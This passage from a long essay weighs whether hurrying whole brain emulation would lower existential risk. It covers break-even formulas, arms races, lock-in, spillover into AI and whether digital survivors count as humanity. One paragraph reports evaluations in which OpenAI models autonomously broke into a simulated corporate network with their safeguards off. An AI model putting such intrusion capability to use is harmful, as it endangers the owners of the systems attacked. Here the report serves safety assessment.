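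D × h − D × (1 − f) × h = f × h × D

Let r be the transition risk that the hurry adds, for instance through less testing or a race between countries. Any transition risk that humanity would have faced at the later date too appears on both sides and cancels out. As long as all the probabilities are small, bringing emulation forward lowers existential risk if

f × h × D > r

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that nuclear war had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Spread evenly, this makes h 0.001 per cent a year. If emulations removed all of this risk and arrived 20 years sooner, they would reduce existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. A hurried transition that added even a tenth of a percentage point would add five times as much risk as the earlier arrival removed. Ord also estimated the risk from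 climate change at about 1 in 1,000, and warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

Later forecasts disagree about the size of these risks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave a median 0.074 per cent chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, while experts on nuclear risk gave 0.55 per cent. In a report the same year, the researcher John Halstead argued that the risk from climate change was far below Ord's figure. His best guess for the risk from climate change's indirect effects, such as wars, was around 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that emulations remove the whole risk and arrive 20 years early.

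| Hazard and forecast | Existential risk | Yearly risk (h) | Largest r worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, Ord | 0.1% in 100 years | 0.001% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.074% in 78 years | 0.0009% | 0.019% (1 in 5,300) |
| Nuclear war, experts | 0.55% in 78 years | 0.007% | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| Climate change, Ord | 0.1% in 100 years | 0.001% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
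| Climate change, Halstead | 0.001%, if all within 100 years | 0.00001% | 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) |

The tournament figures cover only extinction, so they leave out a war that humanity survives but never recovers from. In a 2024 study by the same institute, experts gave a median 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. If humanity had a 1 per cent chance of never recovering from such a war, 20 years of protection would remove a risk of about 0.05 per cent on the experts' figure and 0.01 per cent on the superforecasters'.

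All of these are upper limits, because f is probably far below 1. Digital people who lived in ordinary data centres and relied on biological technicians might remove hardly any of the risk from nuclear war. D also measures how many years earlier the protection arrives, which may be fewer than for the first emulation. If a research programme produces emulations 20 years early but the robots and chip factories they need arrive no sooner, D is close to zero. Climate change needs a further correction because its worst effects would come late, so removing 20 early years of risk helps less than the average suggests.

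The rule also shows how much sooner emulations would have to arrive for the reduction in a given danger to offset the risk added by hurrying. If hurrying adds 0.1 percentage points of transition risk, and emulations remove half of the risk from nuclear war, they would have to arrive 200 years sooner on Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, or 28 years sooner on the tournament experts' estimate.

The case for developing emulations quickly is stronger for engineered pandemics than for war or climate change. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 within a century, so 20 years of full protection would reduce existential risk by about 0.67 percentage points. Here too, f would be low if digital people depended on biological workers.

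### Whether emulation would end the dangerous period

Some supporters expect a much larger benefit than 20 safer years. They expect digital people to end the period of high risk altogether by spreading beyond the reach of any single disaster. The break-even rule doesn't measure this benefit, because it assumes that emulations will arrive eventually, whatever anyone does. If they would otherwise never arrive, D has no limit. Living with Ord's nuclear risk for 10,000 years would give humanity nearly a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, and preventing that could justify a considerable transition risk. But r would then have to include all the danger of the transition, not only the part that comes from hurrying.

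The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone should assume such an end to the danger. His argument, in the 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, begins with a simple model. Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value of v, and that each century carries the same existential risk q. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q

If q is 20 per cent, V is only 4v, because humanity will probably not last long. Removing all of this century's risk guarantees one century but leaves later ones as dangerous as before, so V rises to 5v. If q is 1 per cent, V rises from 99v to 100v. The gain is v, the value of one century, however high the risk is.

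Reducing risk now is worth vastly more only if humanity is in what Thorstad and others call a time of perils, and only if that period ends soon and the risk then stays extremely low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards. Making this century safe is then worth about 1,600v. If the dangerous period instead lasts 20 centuries, the gain falls to about 30v. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent per century, the gain is about 16v. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need an average risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century, which is about a fourteenth of Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone.

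Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting this. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he sees little evidence that wisdom will grow fast enough or reduce the risk that much. Another comes from an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. He objects that the model treats risk as a by-product of consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually blame new technology. A third is that humanity will settle space. This might help against asteroids, but they are already a tiny part of the risk, and he doubts that settlements would come soon enough or protect against dangers such as hostile AI.

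His objections apply to digital people with some changes. Digital people could settle space far more easily than biological humans, which weakens his point about timing. But their economy would grow by inventing things quickly, which is a reason to expect more risk if new technology is the main source of danger. At Hanson's guess of a thousand times human speed, they would live through a century of their own time in about five weeks. Even if they were ten times as safe per century of experience as humanity is now, they would face a hundred times as much danger per calendar year.

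## The dangers of the transition to digital people

The break-even rule requires an estimate of r, the danger that hurrying would add, and nobody has a reliable one. The argument's fourth premise is a stronger claim, that the total danger of the transition to digital people, hurried or not, is less than the danger they would remove. Researchers can at least work out where the danger would come from and what would increase or reduce it.

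In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for features of the technology that could make it catastrophic and policies that could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the remaining problems.

### Why slower computers would be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. On the day the first emulation works, the largest possible number of digital people is

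population = computing power available ÷ computing power needed per person

If running one emulation takes a whole supercomputer, its owners can't make a million copies of it, and governments and employers have some years to adjust while chips improve. But if the brain science takes another 30 years, chips will keep improving in the meantime, and the same discovery could produce millions of digital people within weeks.

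*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one emulation in realistic detail would need about 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If the first emulation came then, and every chip were used for emulations, they could run 5,000 people. If it came ten years later, and the stock of chips had doubled every year, they could run about 5 million.

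Those 5,000 people would not think very fast, either. Their chips would have to exchange results 10,000 times per simulated second, and above about five times human speed, the calculations alone would take up nearly all the time between exchanges. Each emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same biological person, so hardly anyone would have a commercial reason to make copies. The wage collapse that Hanson predicts could not begin until costs had fallen a long way.

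Simpler emulations would remove this protection. The memo cites an estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes about a thousandth of the computing power needed to copy its biology. If engineers could simplify an emulation that far and reduce its memory use to match, running it for an hour would cost about $40, and the chips in 2027 could run 5 million digital people at once.

If Eckersley and Sandberg are right, r could even be negative, because arriving earlier would make the transition safer. But that depends on how people speed up emulation. Better microscopes would bring it forward without adding danger, while skipping tests would make it more dangerous.

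### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people could then be emulated from the start. If laboratories in several countries had already stored scans of 10,000 people when somebody got the equations right, all 10,000, with their different loyalties, could be emulated within a short time. If the equations came first, whoever scanned the first brain could fill the available computers with copies of one person, all with the same prejudices.

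The cost of scanning makes the second outcome quite likely. According to the 2026 memo, working out the rules by which neurons behave is mostly a one-time expense, since people differ more in their wiring than in those rules, but every new person needs a new scan. Even with faster microscopes than anyone has yet used for this, imaging one brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $4 billion. The first digital population might therefore consist of copies of the few people whom a government or company chose to scan at that price. Scanning ten thousand people would cost $40 trillion, and waiting for the price to fall would give chipmakers the extra years that Eckersley and Sandberg want to avoid.

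The safer order may not be possible. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that nobody can measure and simulate a brain down to the last molecule, so researchers have to decide which details matter, and they can't do that without knowing what each part of the brain is for. This contradicts the roadmap's assumption that the parts and their local rules are enough. If Byrnes is right, a store of scans would be useless until researchers understood the brain, and by then somebody might have used that understanding to build something other than digital people.

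### If thieves can steal computers

Eckersley and Sandberg think much also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can generally keep control of their computers, but it is more likely to upset the balance between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

Criminals already hijack other people's computers, for example to generate cryptocurrency. For digital people, a hijacked computer would be somewhere to live, and a group of emulated hackers could use it to run more hackers. Let b be the number of new copies for which each copy steals hardware every week, and let w be the number of weeks before defenders take the hardware back. Each copy then leads to

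R = b × w

further copies, as an infected person leads to further infections in an epidemic. If each copy steals room for another every two weeks and defenders need four weeks to respond, R is 2 and the group keeps growing. If defenders respond within a week, R is 0.5 and it dies out. A modest improvement in defence could thus decide whether a stolen emulation is a crime or a war.

Thieves could also steal digital people by copying their files. A copy of a weapons designer would know everything the designer knew, and the thieves could run it as often as their hardware allowed, with no regard for the designer's consent or suffering. The original would notice nothing, so governments could never be sure that a rival did not have copies of their best scientists.

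Tests in late 2026 showed how strong automated attackers had become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The newer model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), but its safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

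Defenders can use the same tools, as OpenAI did when it reported the PHP flaw. If emulation is decades away, they may have time to find and repair most of the flaws in today's software. A network built in 2026 is also weak evidence of how secure one designed from the start to hold people would be.

Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on how secure computers can be made. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure. One likely reason is that no single group would have the technology to itself. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone able to take over a data centre would also have the software to run emulations on it. In 2014 they leaned towards thinking that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open research and free software. But nobody can withdraw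 a program once it is public. Developers who are unsure whether computers can be secured could publish their safety tests early and hold back the emulation program until the answer is clearer.

### Arms races and preventive attacks

Scientific American points out that a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. A government would therefore have a strong motive to develop uploading first, and its rivals would know it.

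Suppose two countries are equally close to building the first emulation. If both spend a year on tests, the chance of a disaster that ruins them both falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but if either skips the tests, it stays at 10 per cent. Each country values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and the disaster at 0. If both test, each has an even chance of winning, and its expected value is 0.99 × 60, or about 59. A country that skips the tests while its rival tests is sure to finish first, which raises its expected value to 90. If the rival skips, a country gets 18 by testing and 54 by skipping. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, so both countries skip. Each ends up with 54 instead of 59, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

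A country that has already fallen behind might attack while it still has a chance of winning. Suppose it would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and that fighting would make it lose the equivalent of a fifth of everything at stake, win or lose. An attack is then worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 30 per cent of the stakes. If it waits a year, its rival's economy may be 64 times as large as its own, as in the earlier example of two economies growing at different speeds. It would have no hope of winning and would keep only what the rival chose to leave it. The rival could promise to leave it half, which would be better for both than a war, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was 64 times as strong.

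Governments have acted on this kind of reasoning. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States held back, and China tested a bomb without a war. Fear of nuclear retaliation would discourage an attack on an emulation project in a nuclear-armed country, though perhaps not sabotage or a strike by drones whose origin was hard to prove.

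The project would be difficult to hide. The memo estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, between 1,500 and 4,000 workers, about as many as in a large factory. The emulations would then run in data centres, and the strikes in the Gulf showed how vulnerable those are. Bombers could find these sites, but so could inspectors, which would make a treaty to share or delay the technology much easier to check than one about a project that fits in a basement.

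Governments would probably also see emulation coming. 80,000 Hours counts this as an advantage, because researchers are very likely to emulate a worm before a human, which would give society time to prepare. But rivals could use the same time to prepare to race or attack. If early emulations cost $40,000 an hour, they would hardly be worth a war, but an attacker would be considering how much cheaper they might be in ten years.

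A preventive war would be especially dangerous because it would happen before emulations could protect anyone. The earlier example used invented figures of a 20 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent chance that humanity never recovers from one, which together give an existential risk of 1 per cent. Backups that halved the chance of no recovery would later reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the race raised the chance of war by ten percentage points before any backups existed, it would add the same amount of risk.

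### Lock-in

Even without a war, the transition could leave one ruler permanently in control. 80,000 Hours warns that digital people, who don't age or die, could keep a society's values from changing for a very long time, and that the worst cases include a totalitarian state that never ends.

Dictatorships have ended in several ways that digital rulers could prevent. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975, whereas a digital ruler with backups could live indefinitely. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, but a digital army could consist of copies of one loyal officer. East Germans weakened their government in 1989 by leaving through Hungary, but people running on the government's computers could leave only if the government allowed their files to be transferred.

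Control over copies would also give a ruler new ways to detect dissent and refine propaganda. The police could start a copy of a citizen, tell her that the government had fallen, ask what she had really thought of it, and then delete the copy. The original would never learn about the questioning. Officials could also test versions of a speech on a thousand copies of her and broadcast the one that worked best.

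A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year has an even chance of ending within about 34 years. If such methods cut the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, that period would rise to about 6,900 years. But the ruler would need to control nearly all the hardware within reach, because a free population elsewhere could smuggle messages in or people out. Hackers could do the same, but the secure computers that would make emulation less dangerous between countries would also make a dictator's servers harder to break into.

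Karnofsky, who described the ruler that resets a virtual world whenever his power is in danger, notes that the same stability could protect people's rights. The software could be designed to run only people who have a working way to leave, and no coup or election could repeal that rule. But permanent rules also preserve mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 required the return of escaped slaves, and it took an amendment to end that. Founders of a digital society would do better to lock in very little, perhaps only the right to leave and the means of changing everything else.

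### Emulation before other advanced AI

The most developed argument that emulation could protect humanity is about AI, and barely covers war or climate change. Supporters want emulation to arrive before other AI systems surpass humans, because emulations would start with human motives. An emulation of a kind person, for example, would start out kind. Engineers who build AI in other ways have to give it goals, and could get them wrong.

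Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting near Oxford where thirty researchers discussed whether to speed up emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It gives three conditions for the plan: advanced AI must not be imminent, a concerted effort must be able to make emulation arrive much sooner, and the effort must not create other serious dangers.

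Byrnes lists some ways people could use emulations if they had them in time. They could run many emulations at high speed and let them spend centuries of their own time working out how to make AI safe. They could allow emulations and ban every other kind of human-level AI. Or they could start from emulations and build something more intelligent, for example by keeping a person's basic drives and enlarging the cortex, though Byrnes doesn't know whether this would be possible or wise.

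80,000 Hours points out that people can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not last in an environment as alien as a digital one. The 2026 memo adds that an emulation might be inaccurate. Antidepressants, lack of sleep or a change in a single gene can affect how a person learns and feels. If an emulation's rules for learning were slightly wrong, it might act normally at first and then drift, like someone on a long course of drugs. According to the memo, an upload could easily turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane", and engineers may understand the internals of a language model better than those of an emulated brain.

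The timing also looks bad. At the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody had emulated a worm. The memo's author expects AI that matches human abilities within five to ten years, but according to the memo's summary, human emulation is decades away unless such AI speeds it up.

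Even with that help, laboratories would need 3 to 12 months to grow neurons and learn the rules they follow, 2 to 4 months to test an emulation on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The total is 7 to 20 months, assuming no attempt fails. Supporters therefore need the world to stop improving other AI during that time.

### Two dangerous transitions

If emulations come first, somebody would probably still build other kinds of AI, since emulations might be less intelligent. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that this could increase the total risk.

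Let k be the existential risk from advanced AI if it comes first, u the risk from the transition to emulations, and k′ the risk from AI once emulations exist. Emulation first is safer only if

u + (1 − u) × k′ < k

If k is 20 per cent and u is 5 per cent, k′ must be below about 16 per cent, so emulations would have to make the later transition about a fifth less dangerous. If u is instead 15 per cent, k′ must be below 6 per cent, and emulations would have to remove more than two-thirds of the danger.

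Supporters have long accepted that emulation would not be the last transition. Salamon said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, that emulation was "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. Emulated researchers could lower k′ by working on safety, but they could also raise it by building more powerful AI sooner, which competition would reward. A ban on other AI would prevent the second transition while the ban lasted. But governments that could enforce a worldwide ban would already have much of the protection that emulation was supposed to provide.

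The 2026 memo estimates what a donor could achieve under these conditions. Its author thinks that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation forward by about nine days, since the AI could soon redo most of the work. Those nine days matter only if a worldwide moratorium on AI collapses during them. The author puts this at about 0.3 per cent, given that there is a moratorium, and gives a 1 per cent chance that the world both has one and has a use for emulations. If emulations that arrived in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the donor's money reduces it by

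0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. The funding bar that an earlier calculation used would demand about 22 in a million for the same money. All of the memo's inputs are guesses, and someone who thought a long moratorium likely would get a much higher figure.

### Half a brain in the wrong hands

Another objection is that the research could do harm even if nobody ever completes an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the EA Forum, grants that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but argues that researchers would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or a working account of how the cortex learns. Companies trying to build more powerful AI could use these results to train systems with some of the brain's ability but none of its humanity. The essay argues that solving anywhere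 between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and that most serious projects would end up in that range.

Consider a hypothetical project with a 10 per cent chance of producing a full emulation, a 60 per cent chance of producing only a partial one, and a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing useful. On average, it would do more good than harm only if a full emulation would be more than six times as good as a partial one would be bad.

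The author considers several ways around the problem. One is secrecy, but the work would take many people many years, and staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Another is to copy the brain without learning anything about it, but a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and would have to practise on pieces first. A third is to copy only the fast electrical signals and leave out the brain's ability to learn. The author expects the result to resemble a person for perhaps half a minute and to be about as useful as existing language models.

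Filling the gaps with machine learning would bring its own danger, because it is much easier to train a missing part to work well than to make it work as the human part did. Every gap that engineers fill this way makes the emulation more capable without making it more human, and weakens the main reason for wanting an emulation.

Defenders of the research reply that it may teach AI companies very little. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, by Randal Koene and Sandberg, concludes that the neuroscience involved won't necessarily reveal advances that help AI. Its publisher, Carboncopies, is a foundation that promotes emulation. The workshop's report says that researchers have not reached a consensus. Few ideas seem to have passed from brain science to AI so far, which supports the defenders. The critical essay accepts this record but attributes it to how little of the brain anyone has yet worked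 out. One company, Flourish, has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would speed up AI by about a day and reduce existential risk by only three in a million. Losing that day of preparation would outweigh the benefit if an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would lower the danger from it by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

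### Byrnes's defence of brain mapping

Byrnes agrees that a project to build true human emulations would produce dangerous abilities along the way, but he is enthusiastic about mapping brains because he wants scientists to understand the brain's innate drives before its learning systems. The cortex and some other regions run large learning systems, which he regards as the key to human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, which make pain feel bad and company feel good, and he thinks morality and friendship ultimately grow from them. He thinks people would be in a very dangerous position if they knew how to build a brain-like learner but not how to make it care about anyone.

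He argues that a map of connections would help researchers understand the drives much more than the learning. In the cortex, a map mainly records what one animal has learned and reveals little about how it learned. It is like having a trained AI network's settings without the training method. Scientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so a map of a whole brain would probably add little there. The hypothalamus, by contrast, has hundreds of small, specialized circuits. Laboratories work through only a few of them each year, and a cheap map would show them where to look.

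Byrnes thinks that if complete maps of human brains already existed when somebody worked out how the cortex learns, emulations might arrive a year or two before other brain-like AI, given effort, secrecy and luck. But these emulations could be as clever as the people they were copied from while lacking the drives that made those people safe.

The critical essay calls this defence slightly persuasive, but only for mapping, and doubts that anyone can reliably predict which research will stay harmless. It points out that AI safety researchers also published work they expected to help with safety, and some of it made AI more powerful. Byrnes replies in effect that past mistakes are a reason to examine each project more carefully, and that refusing all such work would prevent nearly all progress on safety. By his reasoning, a donor worried about spillover should fund maps of the hypothalamus before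 models of the cortex.

### Which dangers caution could remove

More time and care would greatly reduce some of these dangers, but others are inherent to emulation.

| Danger | What caution could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty emulations | Test on animals, then in short human runs | Changes of character that take years to appear |
| A race between countries | Agree on tests and share the results | The temptation to cheat |
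| Preventive attack | Allow inspections and share access early | A lead that grows too fast for promises to hold |
| Stolen computing power | Secure the hardware before anyone lives on it | Flaws that nobody has found |
| A sudden population boom | Limit copying | Faster chips with every year of delay |
| Lock-in | Divide control of the hardware and guarantee a right to leave | Rulers who need not die and guards who can be copied |
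| A second transition | Delay other advanced AI | The possibility of building it later |
| Spillover into AI | Choose carefully what to fund and publish | Partial emulations on the way to whole ones |

A ten-year delay with no testing and no new treaty would not make faulty emulations or a race less likely, and it would make the population boom worse.

Suppose a hurried transition would add 1 percentage point of existential risk from haste and 0.5 points from dangers that no caution can remove. Suppose also that emulations would remove all of the nuclear risk that Ord estimated, 0.1 per cent a century, for the next thousand years, a reduction of about 1 point. A hurried transition would then add 1.5 points of risk and remove 1, so humanity would be safer without it. If 50 years of careful preparation removed the danger from haste, the transition would add 0.5 points, and humanity would face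 0.05 points of nuclear risk while it waited. That total is less than the risk removed, so the transition would be worth making.

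## Whether digital survivors would count as humanity's survival

The calculations so far rely on the argument's fifth premise, that humanity has survived a catastrophe if digital people have. Suppose a war kills every biological human, but a million emulations keep running in a mountain bunker with their own reactor, robots and chip factory. They remember human childhoods, speak human languages and mourn human friends. People who agree on every fact about these survivors can still disagree about whether humanity has died out.

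### What kind of extinction it would be

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses on extinction partly because the survival of the human species is a fairly concrete goal that most people share. Emulations make that goal less concrete, because they would not belong to the species but might carry on much of what people value in it.

Under Bostrom's definition, the million emulations would count as survivors because they are intelligent life that began on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill would count them if their moral status were at least comparable to ours, because they use "human" for our own species and for any descendants that meet that condition, even non-biological ones. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that if successors count, killing every member of *Homo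 sapiens* is closer to genocide than to omnicide, the murder of everyone. Torres is writing about killing by an AI, but the point would also apply to the war.

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of human extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. A war that killed all biological humans but left emulations running would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it also caused normative extinction would depend on what the emulations were like.

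The meanings of these terms are not yet settled. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal extinction" more narrowly, for cases in which we also leave no successors. By that definition, the war would not cause terminal extinction either.

Even in the first sense, terminal extinction has to be permanent, so the emulations might prevent it. If the bunker held frozen embryos and its engineers learned to build artificial wombs, biological children could be born within a generation. The emulations would then have saved the species whether or not they counted as part of humanity, and the argument from backups would not need its fifth premise. But nobody can yet grow a child outside a human body, and the children would need food, air and somewhere safe to live.

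Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, argues that humanity can fail to survive even if *Homo sapiens* does. In *‘Humanity’*, she imagines three such cases: a last man and woman who can stay alive but can never rebuild a population, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. These cases suggest defining humanity by what people can do and enjoy. Uploads who reason, make art and flourish would then count as part of humanity.

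She rejects that conclusion and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Who writes the symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us that human beings do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. By her definition, the war ends humanity, and she thinks intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than extinction.

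The appeal to kinship is more convincing against machines with no human past than against emulations. A soldier would probably feel some kinship with his uploaded mother if she still asked after his children. Finneron-Burns also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each human generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the people before it. Frick says the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. The bunker is the opposite case, since its inhabitants would keep the memories and the culture but not the species. Anyone who shares Frick's reaction has some reason to count those inhabitants as humanity's survival.

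| Definition | Would humanity have died out? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: intelligent life that began on Earth | No |
| Greaves and MacAskill: our species, or descendants of comparable moral status | No, if emulations have that status |
| Torres: terminal extinction, in the first sense | Yes, unless the emulations bring the species back |
| Torres: final extinction | No |
| Torres: normative extinction | Only if the emulations lack something essential |
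| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Yes |

How much this question matters depends on why extinction is bad. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Some philosophers, including Torres, think extinction is bad only because of the process. On this view, the war is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and a million digital survivors hardly change that.

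Others think the state after extinction is also bad, and perhaps far worse, because of everything it rules out. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. Science and the search for a just society would also be left unfinished. The philosopher Günther Anders added that everyone who had ever lived would die a "second death", because nobody would be left to remember them. A million emulations with a good library could prevent much of this, so for these philosophers it matters a great deal whether the emulations would count as humanity's survival.

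Torres warns that if a broad definition treats digital successors as just as good as biological people, someone might want to replace us with them on purpose. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. But supporters of backups can count the million as survivors of the war and still regard killing biological people to make room for emulations as mass murder.

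### Whether the survivors would feel anything

If the emulations are not conscious, and so experience nothing, it is doubtful that they would count as humanity's survival even under definitions that might otherwise include them. An essay in Scientific American calls this the biggest risk of uploading, since the world would lose the emotions that make life worth living. It adds that uploads could also be conscious in a different way because of their hardware, with feelings less pleasant than ours.

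The main reason to expect digital people to be conscious is functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what a system does with its inputs and its other states, whatever the system is made of. If pain is any state that plays a certain role in the brain, then a faithful emulation of the brain has pain too. Many philosophers reject functionalism, but David Chalmers has an argument for conscious uploads that does not assume it.

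Suppose surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If she feels nothing once her brain is all chips, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion ended her consciousness. A slow fade would mean that, halfway through, Ana saw a tomato as dull greyish pink while sincerely reporting bright red and reasoning normally about everything else. Chalmers finds both too implausible to accept and concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

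One objection is that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see. Supporters can reply that those patients' brains no longer work normally, whereas Ana's does.

The other weak point is that Ana ends up with a brain of chips wired together like neurons, while an emulation is a program whose neurons are numbers in an ordinary computer's memory. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Tononi infers that even a perfect simulation of a brain on a conventional computer would feel practically nothing. The philosopher Ned Block suspects that consciousness needs biology.

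Asking themselves would not tell the emulations whether they were conscious. The processes in Ana's brain that made her say "I am conscious" would make her emulation say it too, whether or not the emulation was conscious. Even among the people Caviola and Saad surveyed, the median estimate was roughly a one-in-eight chance that no brain simulation could have experiences.

If the doubters are right, the emulations might rebuild the cities, settle other planets and write moving poems about the war without feeling anything. Some writers call this a "zombie universe", after the philosophers' term for a being that acts exactly like a person but has no experience, and argue that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. A civilisation without experience contains no happiness, and it could take over all the matter and energy that conscious beings might have used. Torres says that most people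 who hope for a digital future would judge a zombie universe no better than final extinction.

Conscious people could also die out without a war. If everyone believed uploading was safe and gradually chose it for longer life and better surroundings, the last conscious person might die without anyone noticing that something had gone wrong.

A few people would judge a zombie universe less harshly. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might even welcome it, since nobody in it would suffer. Someone who values knowledge and art for their own sake might see some worth in a civilisation that kept proving theorems.

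For most people, though, the argument is strong against replacing biological humans but weak against keeping digital backups. If everyone uploads voluntarily and the uploads feel nothing, the world loses 8 billion conscious lives and all their descendants. In the test case, the war would have killed those people anyway. Unconscious emulations would be no help in themselves, but they would do little further harm unless they prevented another conscious species from evolving later. They might do some good by raising the children from the frozen embryos.

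### Whether anyone has escaped death

Suppose now that the emulations are conscious. In the month before the war, Ana had her brain scanned by a method that left her unharmed. The war then killed her, but one of the emulations has her memories up to the scan. Did Ana survive?

Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a patient who is dying after a car crash and can choose between uploading and a dangerous transplant of the brain into a new body. Taveira recommends uploading because it preserves functional and psychological continuity, so the patient's memories, character and ways of thinking carry on. If this continuity is what makes someone the same person, Ana is alive in the bunker.

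The month before the war makes this harder to accept. Ana was still alive after the scan, so if the emulation was already running, two people had her past. They could not both be Ana, because then they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was reading. If the emulation was somebody else at that point, it is hard to see how a bomb falling on Ana could turn it into her. Taveira responds to such puzzles by caring about psychological continuity instead of strict identity. Parfit held a similar view, but it may not comfort people who fear death, and Ana would still have had good reason to be frightened as the missiles approached.

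Humanity can survive whether or not an emulation is the same person as the original. It has already survived the death of everyone born before about 1900. Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers often write about humanity as something that would still be the same if different people made it up. She compares it to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die. If Ana's emulation is a new person who remembers being Ana, then the million emulations in the bunker are new people too. Those who argue that humanity would survive through them can accept this. Someone who pays for brain preservation to escape death can't, because they would be paying for somebody else to live.

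For people with person-affecting views, it still matters whether the million digital survivors are the same people who lived before the war. On those views, the lives of new people do nothing to make up for the dead, but if the survivors are the same people, at least a million who would have died have been saved.

### Survivors in misery or servitude

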